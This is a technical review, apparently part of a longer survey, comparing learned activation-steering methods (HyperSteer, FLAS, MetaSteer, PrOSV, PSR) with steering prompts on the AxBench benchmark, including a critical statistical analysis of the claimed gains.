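| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |

On concepts seen in training (held-in), HyperSteer beats the prompt by 0.011 on the 2B model and 0.016 on the 9B model, closing 105% and 104% of the gap. On concepts not seen in training (held-out), it trails the prompt by 0.154 and 0.157. The prompt scored slightly better on held-out concepts than on held-in ones, so the held-out concepts weren't harder in themselves.

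The held-out scores are still impressive for steering. Given only a description of each held-out concept, HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934. RePS vectors, each trained on examples of its own concept, scored 0.606 and 0.892 on the held-in list.

Most of HyperSteer's advantage over older vectors comes from adapting to the instruction. On the 2B model, the description-only version produces one vector per concept and scores about the same as ReFT-r1 on held-in concepts. Adding cross-attention to the steered model's activations raises the description-only score by 0.230 on the 2B model and 0.340 on the 9B model. Supplying the instruction as text raises it by only 0.035 and 0.091. The comparison is slightly confounded because the description-only version scales its vectors to a fixed length, while the other two can vary the length. But the text version gains little even with that freedom. Access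 to the steered model's own activations therefore seems to matter most, presumably because Δ has to change those activations.

Sun and colleagues also shrank the hypernetwork for the 2B model and tested it on ten concepts after a single pass through the training data. Cutting it from 20 layers to 2 lowered the held-in score only from 0.733 to 0.707, but the held-out score fell from 0.623 to 0.549. Averages over ten concepts are rough, but these are consistent with a shallow network learning the training concepts fairly well and needing more depth to interpret new descriptions. The held-out score also rose with the number of training concepts, by roughly the same amount each time that number was multiplied by a given factor.

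### First place on the AxBench leaderboard

HyperSteer ranks first on Stanford NLP's leaderboard with an average of 0.917, but that average covers only two of the four settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on the same two.

The two missing settings would probably lower HyperSteer's average, because one of them is layer 31 of the 9B model, where steering vectors do badly. Including them lowers ReFT-r1's average from 0.570 to 0.543 and RePS's from 0.749 to 0.720, but the prompt's by only 0.009. If HyperSteer's average fell as much as ReFT-r1's and RePS's, it would be about 0.89, level with the prompt's.

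The leaderboard entry uses HyperSteer's held-in scores, so its first place reflects performance on concepts for which it had 72 examples each. On held-out concepts, HyperSteer averages 0.771 over the same two settings, and the prompt averages 0.927. As of June 2025, the prompt was still clearly better for a new concept.

### FLAS replaces the vector with a velocity

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, reported the first held-out scores above the prompt's that May. Their method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), also takes a concept description as input, but it doesn't produce a single vector. It treats the activations as a point that moves through space, and trains a network v to give the point's velocity:

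dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

Here c is the concept description and t is the time since the movement began. The function v is called a velocity field because it assigns a speed and direction to every position h. The steered activations are the point's position when the clock reaches the flow time T:

h(T) = h(0) + ∫₀ᵀ v(h(t), t, c) dt

FLAS approximates this integral with Euler's method, which replaces a curved path with a few short straight steps. By default it takes three:

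hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/3)·v(hₖ, kT/3, c), for k = 0, 1, 2

All the main results use T = 2, so each of the three steps covers 2/3 of a unit of time. The network computes a velocity from the activations at t = 0 and moves them along it, then does the same from the updated activations at t = 2/3 and t = 4/3. If v always returned the same vector w, the three steps would add up to h + T·w, which is ordinary steering with T as the steering factor. FLAS can do more because its direction can depend on the activations and change between steps.

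The network v is a single transformer layer, initialized with Gemma's weights at that layer. Like HyperSteer, it uses cross-attention, but with the roles reversed, so the text's activations supply the queries and the concept description supplies the keys and values. The layer then lets each token draw on earlier tokens before it outputs a velocity. For the 2B model, FLAS trains 98 million weights and HyperSteer trains 2.6 billion. For the 9B model, the counts are 255 million and 9.2 billion.

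FLAS repeats this calculation for every token of the answer. Jin and colleagues found that the total changes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The repeated calculation makes each new token take 52% longer to produce on the 2B model and 39% longer on the 9B model. HyperSteer adds almost no delay once the model starts writing, but it makes the initial processing of the prompt take more than three times as long.

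The training loss has two parts:

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens, steered activations) + 0.1 · mean cos(v̄ₐ, v̄ᵦ)

The first part of the loss is the language-modelling loss on the concept answers. The second part averages the last step's velocity over all tokens of an example to get v̄, then compares these averages between examples with different concepts. It rises when two concepts push the activations in similar directions. Jin and colleagues argue that without this penalty, the network could settle early on one direction for every concept. AxBench's data makes that a real risk, because the training answers share a somewhat strained style whatever the concept.

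During training, T varies at random between 0.5 and 2, much as RePS varies its steering factor. Jin and colleagues then used T = 2 for every concept, where AxBench lets other methods choose the best of 14 strengths for each one. FLAS gave up that advantage and still scored higher:

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
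| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

On held-out concepts, FLAS scores 0.253 higher than prompting on the 2B model and 0.022 higher on the 9B model. Its score also drops much less than HyperSteer's between concepts seen in training and held-out ones, by 0.010 on the 2B model and 0.072 on the 9B model, compared with 0.134 and 0.157 for HyperSteer.

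### How many concepts FLAS needs, and which parts matter

Jin and colleagues trained versions of FLAS for the 2B model on 9 concepts, 500 concepts, about 1,900, about 5,500 and all of the roughly 16,000. The held-out score rose with each larger training set. It passed the prompt's 0.762 between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still rising at 16,000. When the training set was small, a longer flow time at test partly made up for the shortfall by expressing the concept more strongly.

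Prompting scores much higher on the 9B model, and FLAS only roughly matched it there after training on the full set. If FLAS also keeps improving with more training concepts on that model, it might clearly beat prompting, but Jin and colleagues ran the scaling test only on the smaller model.

They also removed or changed parts of FLAS one at a time, again on the 2B model with held-out concepts:

| Version of FLAS | Held-out score |
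|---|---|
| Standard (three steps, layer 20) | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Four steps | 0.981 |
| Five steps | 1.011 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No penalty for similar directions | 0.932 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 0.969 |
| No cross-attention to the concept | 0.109 |
| Steering at layer 10 | 1.044 |
| Steering at layer 15 | 0.946 |

The collapse without cross-attention is expected, because the network then receives no information about which concept to bring out. Among the other changes, going from three steps to one lowers the score by far the most, by 0.178. One-step FLAS still scores 0.229 above HyperSteer's 0.608, so taking several steps accounts for less than half of FLAS's lead on this model. Some of the rest may come from computing a separate change for each token, and some from differences between the two tests.

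Jin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that effective steering requires curved paths that differ from token to token. In a ten-step version, they found that the paths bend clearly. The early steps had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with the late steps, while the late steps had similarities above 0.7 with one another. This shows that FLAS learned to use curved paths, but it is weaker evidence that steering requires them. The three-step version also used three times as much computation as the one-step version, so a larger network that takes one step would be a fairer comparison.

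### Does FLAS consistently beat the prompt?

Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to "consistently outperform prompting" on AxBench. On the 2B model, sampling error can't explain its lead over prompting, which scored 0.762. The main held-out evaluation used 100 concepts with 10 instructions each, and the 95% confidence interval for FLAS's 2B score was 0.968 to 1.060. On all 500 held-out concepts, FLAS scored 1.003, with an interval of 0.984 to 1.022. Both intervals are far above prompting's score.

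The FLAS paper reports no confidence interval for the 9B model. On the 2B model, the standard error of an average over 100 concepts was 0.024. If scores on the 9B model vary about as much from concept to concept, its interval runs from roughly 1.07 to 1.16, which includes the prompt's 1.091. FLAS's lead of 0.022 would then be smaller than one standard error, and it would take about 460 concepts to distinguish it from zero, even if the prompt's own score were exact. By the same reasoning, HyperSteer's held-in leads of 0.011 and 0.016 are too small to distinguish from zero, since an average over 500 concepts still has a standard error of about 0.01.

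These intervals also leave out random variation between training runs. Each version of FLAS in the table above has only one score, and some differences between versions are hard to explain without such variation. Four steps did worse than both three and five, and layer 15 worse than both layers 10 and 20. If training variation can shift a score by 0.03 or more, it could easily reverse the result on the 9B model.

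A bigger problem is that Jin and colleagues copied the prompt's scores from Sun and colleagues instead of running the prompt themselves. The list of held-out concepts behind those scores isn't public, so Jin and colleagues drew their own. FLAS and the prompt were therefore scored on different concepts and can't be compared concept by concept. A random draw of 100 concepts shouldn't shift the average by much, though, since FLAS scored between 0.994 and 1.023 on five separate samples of 100.

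FLAS could also write longer answers, up to 256 tokens, while Sun and colleagues followed AxBench's standard limit of 128. In their work on RePS, Wu and colleagues found that prompted models usually score higher when allowed longer answers. Extra length probably doesn't account for a lead of 0.253, but it could well account for 0.022.

Re-running the prompt on the same 100 concepts at the same length would have settled the matter with little compute. Jin and colleagues did run it for six published examples on the 2B model, which they chose to show FLAS succeeding where the prompt fails. In each one, the steering prompt included an instruction to work in the concept even if it seemed out of place, but the judge found no trace of the concept in the answer. This suggests that FLAS wins so clearly on the small model because prompting depends on the model following odd requests, which Gemma-2-2B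 often doesn't do.

In one example where FLAS beat prompting, a user asked why stars are hard to see in a city, and the concept was "numerical references or identifiers". The prompted answer explained light pollution in the standard way but without numbers, and scored 0. The FLAS answer attributed a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a US government agency and put a city's annual energy damage at $1,200. In another winning answer, to a question about Nietzsche, FLAS made up a scoring framework with ratings such as "A10B5". Both FLAS answers scored 1.2 overall. They got full marks for following the instruction because for that rating the judge checks only whether an answer is on topic. In an independent re-run on the 2B model, Yang and colleagues found that FLAS lowered even this lenient instruction rating by 0.67, while prompting lowered it by 0.11.

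Results on a third model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, add little support for the claim. FLAS scored 0.960 on held-out concepts with Qwen3-4B, but Jin and colleagues compared this with prompting's 0.762 on Gemma-2-2B and gave no score for prompting Qwen3-4B itself. Qwen3-4B may well follow steering prompts better than Gemma-2-2B does.

FLAS clearly beats the published prompting score on the 2B model and ties it on the 9B model. This is a large advance over HyperSteer, which trailed prompting by about 0.15 on both models.

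### New concepts from the same list

For both HyperSteer and FLAS, the training and held-out concepts are all labels from Gemma's sparse autoencoders, so they share a style ("references to", "phrases indicating") and a range of subjects. Some are near-duplicates. The six published FLAS examples include both "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". A random split can easily put one label of such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

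A concept's label can therefore be new to the network even though the training data already covers most of the concept's content. This overlap would help FLAS and HyperSteer but not prompting, which involves no training on other concepts. Neither paper measures how similar the held-out labels are to the nearest training labels, so it is hard to tell how much the overlap helps. A harder test would use concepts from another source, such as requests that users typed in their own words. Sun and colleagues name the dependence on autoencoder labels as a limitation and suggest collecting concepts from people.

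### MetaSteer runs the prompt again

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) published *MetaSteer* that September. Their method also works from a concept description, and they ran the prompt themselves. It trains one set of low-rank additions (rank 16) to the attention weight matrices in every layer and uses the same set for all concepts. The training data are pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training uses direct preference optimization, the standard form of preference training on which BiPO is based. The loss is BiPO's with d fixed at 1, but it adjusts weights instead of a vector.

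At test time, the user's message contains the instruction under one heading and the concept description under another. Jafari and colleagues tested six models and described the results as transfer to unseen concepts:

| Model | Prompt | MetaSteer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.23 |
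| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 0.06 |

These numbers look much higher than any others on the 2B and 9B models, including the prompt's own. At least part of the reason is the order of averaging. Every score in the table matches, to within rounding, the harmonic mean of the three average ratings that the paper lists beside it. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages, which can only give an equal or lower result. MetaSteer's 1.51 therefore can't be compared with FLAS's 1.015, and the prompt's 1.05 doesn't show that the older figure of 0.762 was too low.

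The table's two columns use the same formula, so comparing them is more useful. On Gemma-2-2B, MetaSteer nearly doubled the average concept rating, from 0.74 to 1.42, and raised fluency from 1.06 to 1.67. But the instruction rating fell from 1.77 to 1.47, and it also fell on the other models except Llama-3.1-8B, where it barely changed.

But MetaSteer changes the model's weights and puts the concept into the prompt as text, so it is not activation steering. In effect, it is a prompted model with extra training in how to follow steering prompts, and it is compared with a prompted model without that training. Its success suggests that a little fine-tuning makes steering prompts work better, but it doesn't show whether editing activations can replace them.

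MetaSteer offers some evidence about concepts that don't come from the autoencoder labels. Jafari and colleagues used the same trained additions to make models answer in a specified language and express personality traits. On the language test, MetaSteer beat the best method they had found for that benchmark on all six models. On the personality test, the two were nearly equal.

In all three model families, MetaSteer's lead over the prompt is smaller on the larger model. FLAS's lead also shrinks, from 0.253 on the 2B model to 0.022 on the 9B model. Larger models follow steering prompts better, which leaves less for a trained method to add. None of these held-out tests used a model larger than 9B, so it is unknown whether FLAS or MetaSteer would still beat a prompt on a 27B model, where a prompt beat RePS by 0.278.

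Another approach is to build the control into the model from the start. In *Steerable by Design* (November 2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues pretrained a 3B model with a separate input for concepts. Given one-sentence descriptions of 100 AxBench concepts, the model expressed the concepts about as strongly as two prompted models of similar size, but its answers were less fluent and less relevant overall.

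## Steering only a few prompt tokens (PrOSV), and results on a 32B model

FLAS recomputes its edit at every token of the answer. Bao and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead used a plain steering vector, h + α·w, and added it to only four tokens of the prompt and none of the answer, a method they call a prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV). They also included the steering factor α in training, so nobody has to choose it afterwards. PrOSV scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 vs. 0.698) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 vs. 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 vs. 1.075).

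### Learning the factor together with the direction

AxBench's usual way of choosing a factor for each concept is slow and noisy. When Bao and colleagues re-ran RePS on the 9B model with ten random splits of the ten test instructions, scores averaged 0.877 and ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. Choosing the factor on all ten instructions raised the score to 1.022. That figure is too high, because a factor can do well by luck on the instructions used to choose it. Choosing a vector's factor from only five answers could therefore lower its score by up to 0.145, which is most of the gap between RePS and the prompt on that model.

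Training α doesn't expand the range of possible steering effects, because the model receives only the product α·w. But it affects how easily training finds a good product, as shown by the near-zero scores of vectors trained with α fixed at 1.

Bao and colleagues set the learning rates using a four-step argument about how each quantity should change with the model's width n, the number of activations per token.

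1. In a working model, individual activations stay about the same size however large n is. The entries of α·w should therefore also keep a constant size, or steering would swamp the activations in wide models or vanish in them.
2. One training step changes α by Δα and w by Δw, so the product changes by Δα·w + α·Δw + Δα·Δw. All three terms should keep a constant size as n grows. Otherwise either α or w would do all the learning.
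3. The Adam optimizer, the standard training algorithm used here, rescales gradients to a roughly constant size. Each change is then about as large as its learning rate, η_α for the factor and η_w for the direction. The last term has size η_α·η_w, so this product must not depend on n. If one rate rises with width, the other has to fall in proportion.
4. The other two terms stay constant as long as the starting values of α and w don't grow faster with n than their learning rates do.

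This leaves one choice open. A common way of starting a random vector gives its entries a size of about 1/√n, so Bao and colleagues let w and η_w scale as 1/√n, and α and η_α as √n. Training then runs as follows:

1. Draw the entries of w at random with variance λ/n, and set α to β·√n.
2. Take a batch of training examples, add α·w at the chosen tokens, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradients for α and w, and update each with its own learning rate.
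4. Repeat, then steer with the final α and w as they are.

The constants β and λ and the actual learning rates still come from a search. The best β for PrOSV on the 2B model was 4, so with a width of about 2,300, the factor started at about 190.

The experiments support the practical advice better than the scaling law. On ten concepts per model, the best concept ratings came from starting factors with β above 1 and a higher learning rate for α than for w. But the search was too coarse to confirm how the best learning rate for α depends on model width. The three models' widths range only from about 2,300 to 5,100, so √n changes by a factor of 1.5, while neighbouring values of η_α in the search were mostly ten times apart.

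The new scheme still needs tuning, but once per model and layer instead of once per vector. Bao and colleagues estimate that this takes up to 768 extra training runs, while the old scheme takes 14 factor tests per vector, so the new scheme needs fewer runs in total after about 55 vectors. This estimate counts a training run and a factor test as equal. A training run takes longer, so it probably takes more than 55 vectors for the new scheme to save time.

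### Which tokens to steer

While a model processes a prompt, each layer stores keys and values for every token, and the answer's tokens later attend to them. Changing the activations at a few prompt tokens can therefore influence the whole answer. LoReFT already worked this way, and PrOSV does so by adding a single vector at the first two and last two prompt tokens.

In Gemma's chat format, none of these four tokens belongs to the user's request. The first two mark the start of the text and of the user's turn, and the last two introduce the model's reply. The first two have the same activations for every request because later tokens can't affect them. The final token directly helps determine the first word of the answer.

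Bao and colleagues compared steering different sets of tokens on ten concepts per model, with three random seeds. For each set, they searched over training settings and reported the best overall score and the best concept rating.

| Tokens steered | 2B, overall | 2B, concept | 9B, overall | 9B, concept | 32B, overall | 32B, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including the answer | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
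| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| First 4 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Steering the whole prompt produced the highest concept ratings on every model but the lowest overall scores. Bao and colleagues suggest that it shifts the model's attention from the task to the concept. The edit changes the tokens that contain the request, so an answer to a question about baking a cake may discuss the concept at length and say little about baking. This lowers the instruction rating, and because the overall score is a harmonic mean, one low rating reduces it sharply.

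Steering every token also steers the whole prompt, yet its concept ratings were lower, presumably because a vector that also acts on each generated token has to stay weak enough to keep the text readable.

The two scores in each pair may come from different training settings, so the table doesn't show that a single vector achieved both. Bao and colleagues' plots of concept ratings against instruction ratings show more clearly how the two combine. On all three models, steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best balance, and steering every token gave the worst.

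A full-sequence vector, which acts on every token, can't simply be reused at these four positions. The full-sequence and PrOSV vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.25, so they point in largely different directions.

### AxBench scores, and the margin on Qwen2.5-32B

The main tests used 500 concepts on each Gemma model and 100 on Qwen2.5-32B, with AxBench's usual limit of 128 tokens per answer. "Preference loss" below means the RePS loss. Bao and colleagues used only the first half of that loss for their own vectors.

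| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 | 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| PrOSV, preference loss | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Full-sequence, trained factor, preference loss | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Full-sequence, chosen factor (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| PrOSV, language-modelling loss | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Full-sequence, trained factor, language-modelling loss | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
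| Full-sequence, chosen factor, language-modelling loss | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

On the 9B model, PrOSV closes 62% of the gap and RePS closes 59%. Their scores differ by 0.013, which is less than the variation between random splits of the test instructions.

PrOSV gained far more on Qwen2.5-32B. With the preference loss, training the factor added 0.035, and steering only four prompt tokens added another 0.120. The first gain may mostly reflect bad luck in choosing factors for RePS. When Bao and colleagues chose the factors on all ten test instructions, RePS scored 1.138, higher than PrOSV. The second gain doesn't have this problem, because neither of the two vectors compared needed a factor to be chosen.

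PrOSV's lead of 0.042 over the prompt on Qwen2.5-32B is too small to distinguish from zero. Across the 100 concepts, the standard deviation was 0.338 for PrOSV and 0.240 for the prompt, which gives standard errors of 0.034 and 0.024. If the two sets of scores are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.041, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.12. Distinguishing a lead of this size from zero would take roughly 375 concepts with the same spread.

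Bao and colleagues tested both methods on the same concepts and instructions, so the scores aren't fully independent. A concept-by-concept comparison could be more precise, but the two methods' scores would need a correlation of about 0.78 for the lead to be significant. Bao and colleagues don't report the correlation. They also trained each vector only once, so the interval doesn't include variation between training runs.

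The Gemma results are much more reliable. With 500 concepts, PrOSV's standard error is about 0.017 on both models, so its lead of 0.105 on the 2B model and its deficit of 0.170 on the 9B model are both unlikely to be due to chance.

PrOSV's larger standard deviation on Qwen2.5-32B means its quality varies more from concept to concept. On the 2B model, PrOSV's ten worst concepts with the language-modelling loss all concerned code or mathematics, including HTML markup and end-of-comment markers. Seven of the ten had an overall score of 0. The mismatch between training and test instructions that Wu and colleagues corrected for Gemma-3 may partly explain these low scores.

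### Arithmetic, general knowledge and longer inputs

Bao and colleagues also measured how steering affects accuracy on tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, shortened versions of a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of school maths problems. They averaged the results over 50 concepts. The vectors below use the preference loss and a trained factor.

| Accuracy (%) | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, GSM8K | 32B, GSM8K | 2B, MMLU | 9B, MMLU | 32B, MMLU |
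|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 54.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 53.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| PrOSV | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.2 |
| Full-sequence vector | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 41.3 | 39.2 |

The full-sequence vectors removed almost all of the models' ability to do arithmetic. PrOSV did far less damage, but it still lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score on the maths problems by 18 points, compared with 4 for the prompt. Some of these losses were due to the form of the answer. When the concept was programming constructs, for example, Qwen2.5-32B worked out the price of a sandwich order in Python code that would have printed the right total. The scoring counted this as wrong because the answer never stated the number. Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of side effects but did not include PrOSV.

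Weakening a full-sequence vector protects arithmetic but makes the steering easier to override. On Qwen2.5-32B, halving the vector's factor raised accuracy on the maths problems from 6.9% to 77.6%, close to PrOSV's level. Bao and colleagues then rewrote the test instructions to forbid the concept. Under this attack, the vector's overall score fell from 0.925 at full strength to 0.141 at half strength, while PrOSV scored 0.775. The steering prompt scored only 0.125 because the model mostly obeyed the user's ban.

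The maths problems also served as a test of longer inputs. Each prompt contained five worked examples and ran to about 1,000 tokens, compared with an average of 14 to 17 in the main tests. The judge gave these answers the usual overall score:

| Method | 2B | 9B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.029 | 1.333 | 1.472 |
| PrOSV | 0.389 | 0.581 | 1.077 |
| Full-sequence vector | 0.696 | 0.746 | 0.903 |

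The prompt scores higher than PrOSV on every model, including the two where PrOSV had scored higher with short inputs. On Qwen2.5-32B, it leads by 0.395, more than five standard errors. PrOSV's answers stayed on topic, with instruction ratings above 1.9 throughout, but its average concept rating on the 2B model was only 0.358. Four edited tokens among a thousand others seem to have too little influence there.

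Bao and colleagues describe PrOSV as robust to longer inputs on Qwen2.5-32B, and its score fell only slightly, from 1.102 on short inputs to 1.077 on long ones. The prompt's score rose by 0.412. Input length may not fully explain that rise, because the task was also different and answers could run to 512 tokens instead of 128.

### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

RePS has scores on all five models, so it allows a more consistent comparison than PrOSV, which has scores on three. A minus sign means the prompt scored higher.

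| Model | Prompt | RePS minus prompt | PrOSV minus prompt | Concepts | Answer limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.058 | 0.105 | 500 | 128 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | −0.183 | −0.170 | 500 | 128 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | −0.256 | – | 100 | 768 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | −0.278 | – | 100 | 768 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | −0.113 | 0.042 | 100 | 128 |

Across the rows, RePS falls further behind as model size increases to 27B, then recovers more than half of the lost ground at 32B. Size alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden reversal between two similarly sized models. The other differences between those two rows are more likely causes.

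The shorter limit on answer length may have lowered the prompt's score on Qwen2.5-32B, which was 0.487 below its score on Gemma-3-27B.

The model family also changed, and Qwen2.5-32B may be less likely than Gemma to follow a request to bring up an irrelevant topic. Bao and colleagues' steering prompts scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.060 on Qwen2.5-32B, with 100 concepts each. They conclude that prompting "saturates" at 9B while steering vectors continue to benefit from scale. But the prompt's score rose from 12B to 27B within Gemma-3, so the levelling off could be specific to Qwen or to short answers.

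The concepts and training data also differ. The 2B model's concepts come from its own list. The three largest models each used 100 concepts from the 9B list, but Wu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues selected theirs separately. Gemma-3's vectors were also trained on corrected instructions.

Different tuning could have changed the RePS scores by more than the differences discussed here. On Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues first got about 0.555 with a range of larger training factors, then 0.947 with a range of smaller ones. They acknowledge that their final settings may not be the best. PrOSV has not been scored on Gemma-3, so it is unknown whether it would have done as well against the stronger prompts there.

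The two comparisons within a single model family avoid most of these problems, and neither shows the gap shrinking as models grow. In Gemma-2, PrOSV clearly beat prompting at 2B but clearly trailed it at 9B. The gap between RePS and prompting was nearly the same for the 12B and 27B Gemma-3 models. A better test would use the same concepts, answer limit and tuning effort across several sizes of Qwen2.5.

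Studies of other kinds of steering cover larger models, but most test whether vectors still have an effect, not whether they match a prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors computed by subtraction became less effective from 7B to 13B to 70B. By contrast, *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that the 70B Llama 3 model reached the same peak effect as the 8B model, and that its text degraded less at high steering strengths. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports effects clearly above zero on five models from 24B to 72B, and no detectable trend with size across Qwen3 models up to 14B.

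Other recent results show that steering can work on large models. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports average success rates of 72.5% to 84.3% on Llama-3.1-70B for concepts such as moods, fears and personas. *VERS* (2026) takes a direction found in a 1.7B Qwen3 model and maps it into larger models, including a 235B one, where it shortens their reasoning and reduces expressions of doubt.

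*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares steering with prompting on seven models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families. A steering vector improved the quality of analogies, but explicitly prompting for an analogy worked best. AxBench is still mostly a test of small models. In November 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) used it on Gemma-2-2B, where a separate rank-8 LoRA for each concept scored 0.914. That is well above the original prompt scores of 0.698 and 0.731, but prompting has always been weakest on this model.

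## Training an intervention to copy what a prompt does (PSR)

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and trained an edit to reproduce that change. They call the method Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). RePS, FLAS and PrOSV instead learn from example answers, without using what a prompt does inside the model. The best version of PSR edits every layer. On the layer 20 concepts, it outscored the prompt on both Gemma-2-2B (0.871 to 0.731) and Gemma-2-9B (1.120 to 1.075).

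### A prompt's effect at each token

Suppose a steering prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge leads a model to write a pasta recipe that mentions the bridge. One can then run the finished recipe through the same model again, this time after the user's plain request and without the steering prompt. The words of the recipe are identical in both runs, so any difference in their activations comes from the steering prompt. For token i of the recipe, at a given layer,

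Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the steering prompt) − hᵢ (without it)

Adding Δᵢ at every token of the second run would make its activations match those of the first. In this sense, a prompt is a form of activation steering in which the model computes a new vector for each token.

An ordinary steering vector could copy the prompt perfectly if Δᵢ had the same direction and length at every token. But when Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic (to flatter and agree with the user), Δᵢ at layer 16 was large at some tokens of the answers and close to zero at others. The largest changes tended to come at sentence markers and at branching points, where the answer could turn sycophantic or not. They found similar results for other traits and models.

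The prompt's effect also varies across layers. Δᵢ includes the prompt's effects from earlier layers, so Heyman and Vandeputte also isolated what each layer added. In some layers the prompt added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, and these layers alternated with more active ones. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the last layer with a large contribution, or the one just after it, was the layer that earlier researchers had found by trial and error to be best for single-layer steering. Measuring a prompt's effect may therefore be a way to choose a layer with little compute.

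### When one edited token can replace a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether an edit can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. They proved that it can for a single attention head, under some conditions. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values of earlier tokens. Suppose an existing token has weight aₙ and value vₙ, and the prompt adds a token with weight aₚ and value vₚ. Editing only the existing token gives the same output as adding the prompt token if

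1. the edited token's value is (aₙ·vₙ + aₚ·vₚ)/(aₙ + aₚ), and
2. its weight is aₙ + aₚ.

Moving the existing token's activations partway towards the prompt token's produces the new value. Getting the right attention weight as well requires a direction that changes the token's key but not its value, and the proof assumes that a suitable direction exists.

The weights also depend on which later token is attending, so an edit that is exact for one token can be wrong for another. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch generally grew with prompt length. The proof also covers only one layer and holds all other activations fixed. It shows that edits and prompts can have the same local effect, but not that a single vector can replace a 100-token steering prompt throughout a model.

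### A vector with its own strength at each token

PSR keeps the assumption that the prompt pushes in one direction at each layer, but lets the strength vary:

h → h + α·λ(h)·w

λ(h) = max(0, h·g + b)

The new part is λ(h), a coefficient computed from the token's own activations. Training sets the direction g and the number b, which determine where the edit acts. In the pasta recipe, λ could be zero in the middle of "two cups of flour" and large at the end of the sentence, where a mention of the bridge would fit.

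PSR uses separate vectors for detecting and steering, and computes λ for every token of the answer. ReFT-r1 uses one vector for both and drops the detector after training.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested a single-layer version, S-PSR, and an all-layer version, A-PSR. In A-PSR, each layer has its own w, g and b, and each edit acts on activations that edits at earlier layers have already changed. For Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR trains about 120,000 parameters per concept, compared with about 2,300 for a steering vector.

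They trained both versions with two objectives. Activation matching minimises the squared difference between the edited model's activations and those of the prompted model as both process the same answer. This difference is summed over every layer for A-PSR, and over the edited layer and all later ones for S-PSR. Including the later layers discourages an edit that matches at one layer but causes mismatches at later ones. The other objective, likelihood, is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which does not measure how the model gets to the answer.

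### AxBench scores, and where the gain comes from

The table compares PSR with a constant version, which is the same edit without the coefficient λ.

| Edit | 2B, activation matching | 2B, likelihood | 9B, activation matching | 9B, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant | 0.311 | 0.504 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| One layer, S-PSR | 0.367 | 0.618 | 0.900 | 0.667 |
| All layers, constant | 0.783 | 0.792 | 1.053 | 0.757 |
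| All layers, A-PSR | 0.871 | 0.690 | 1.120 | 0.827 |

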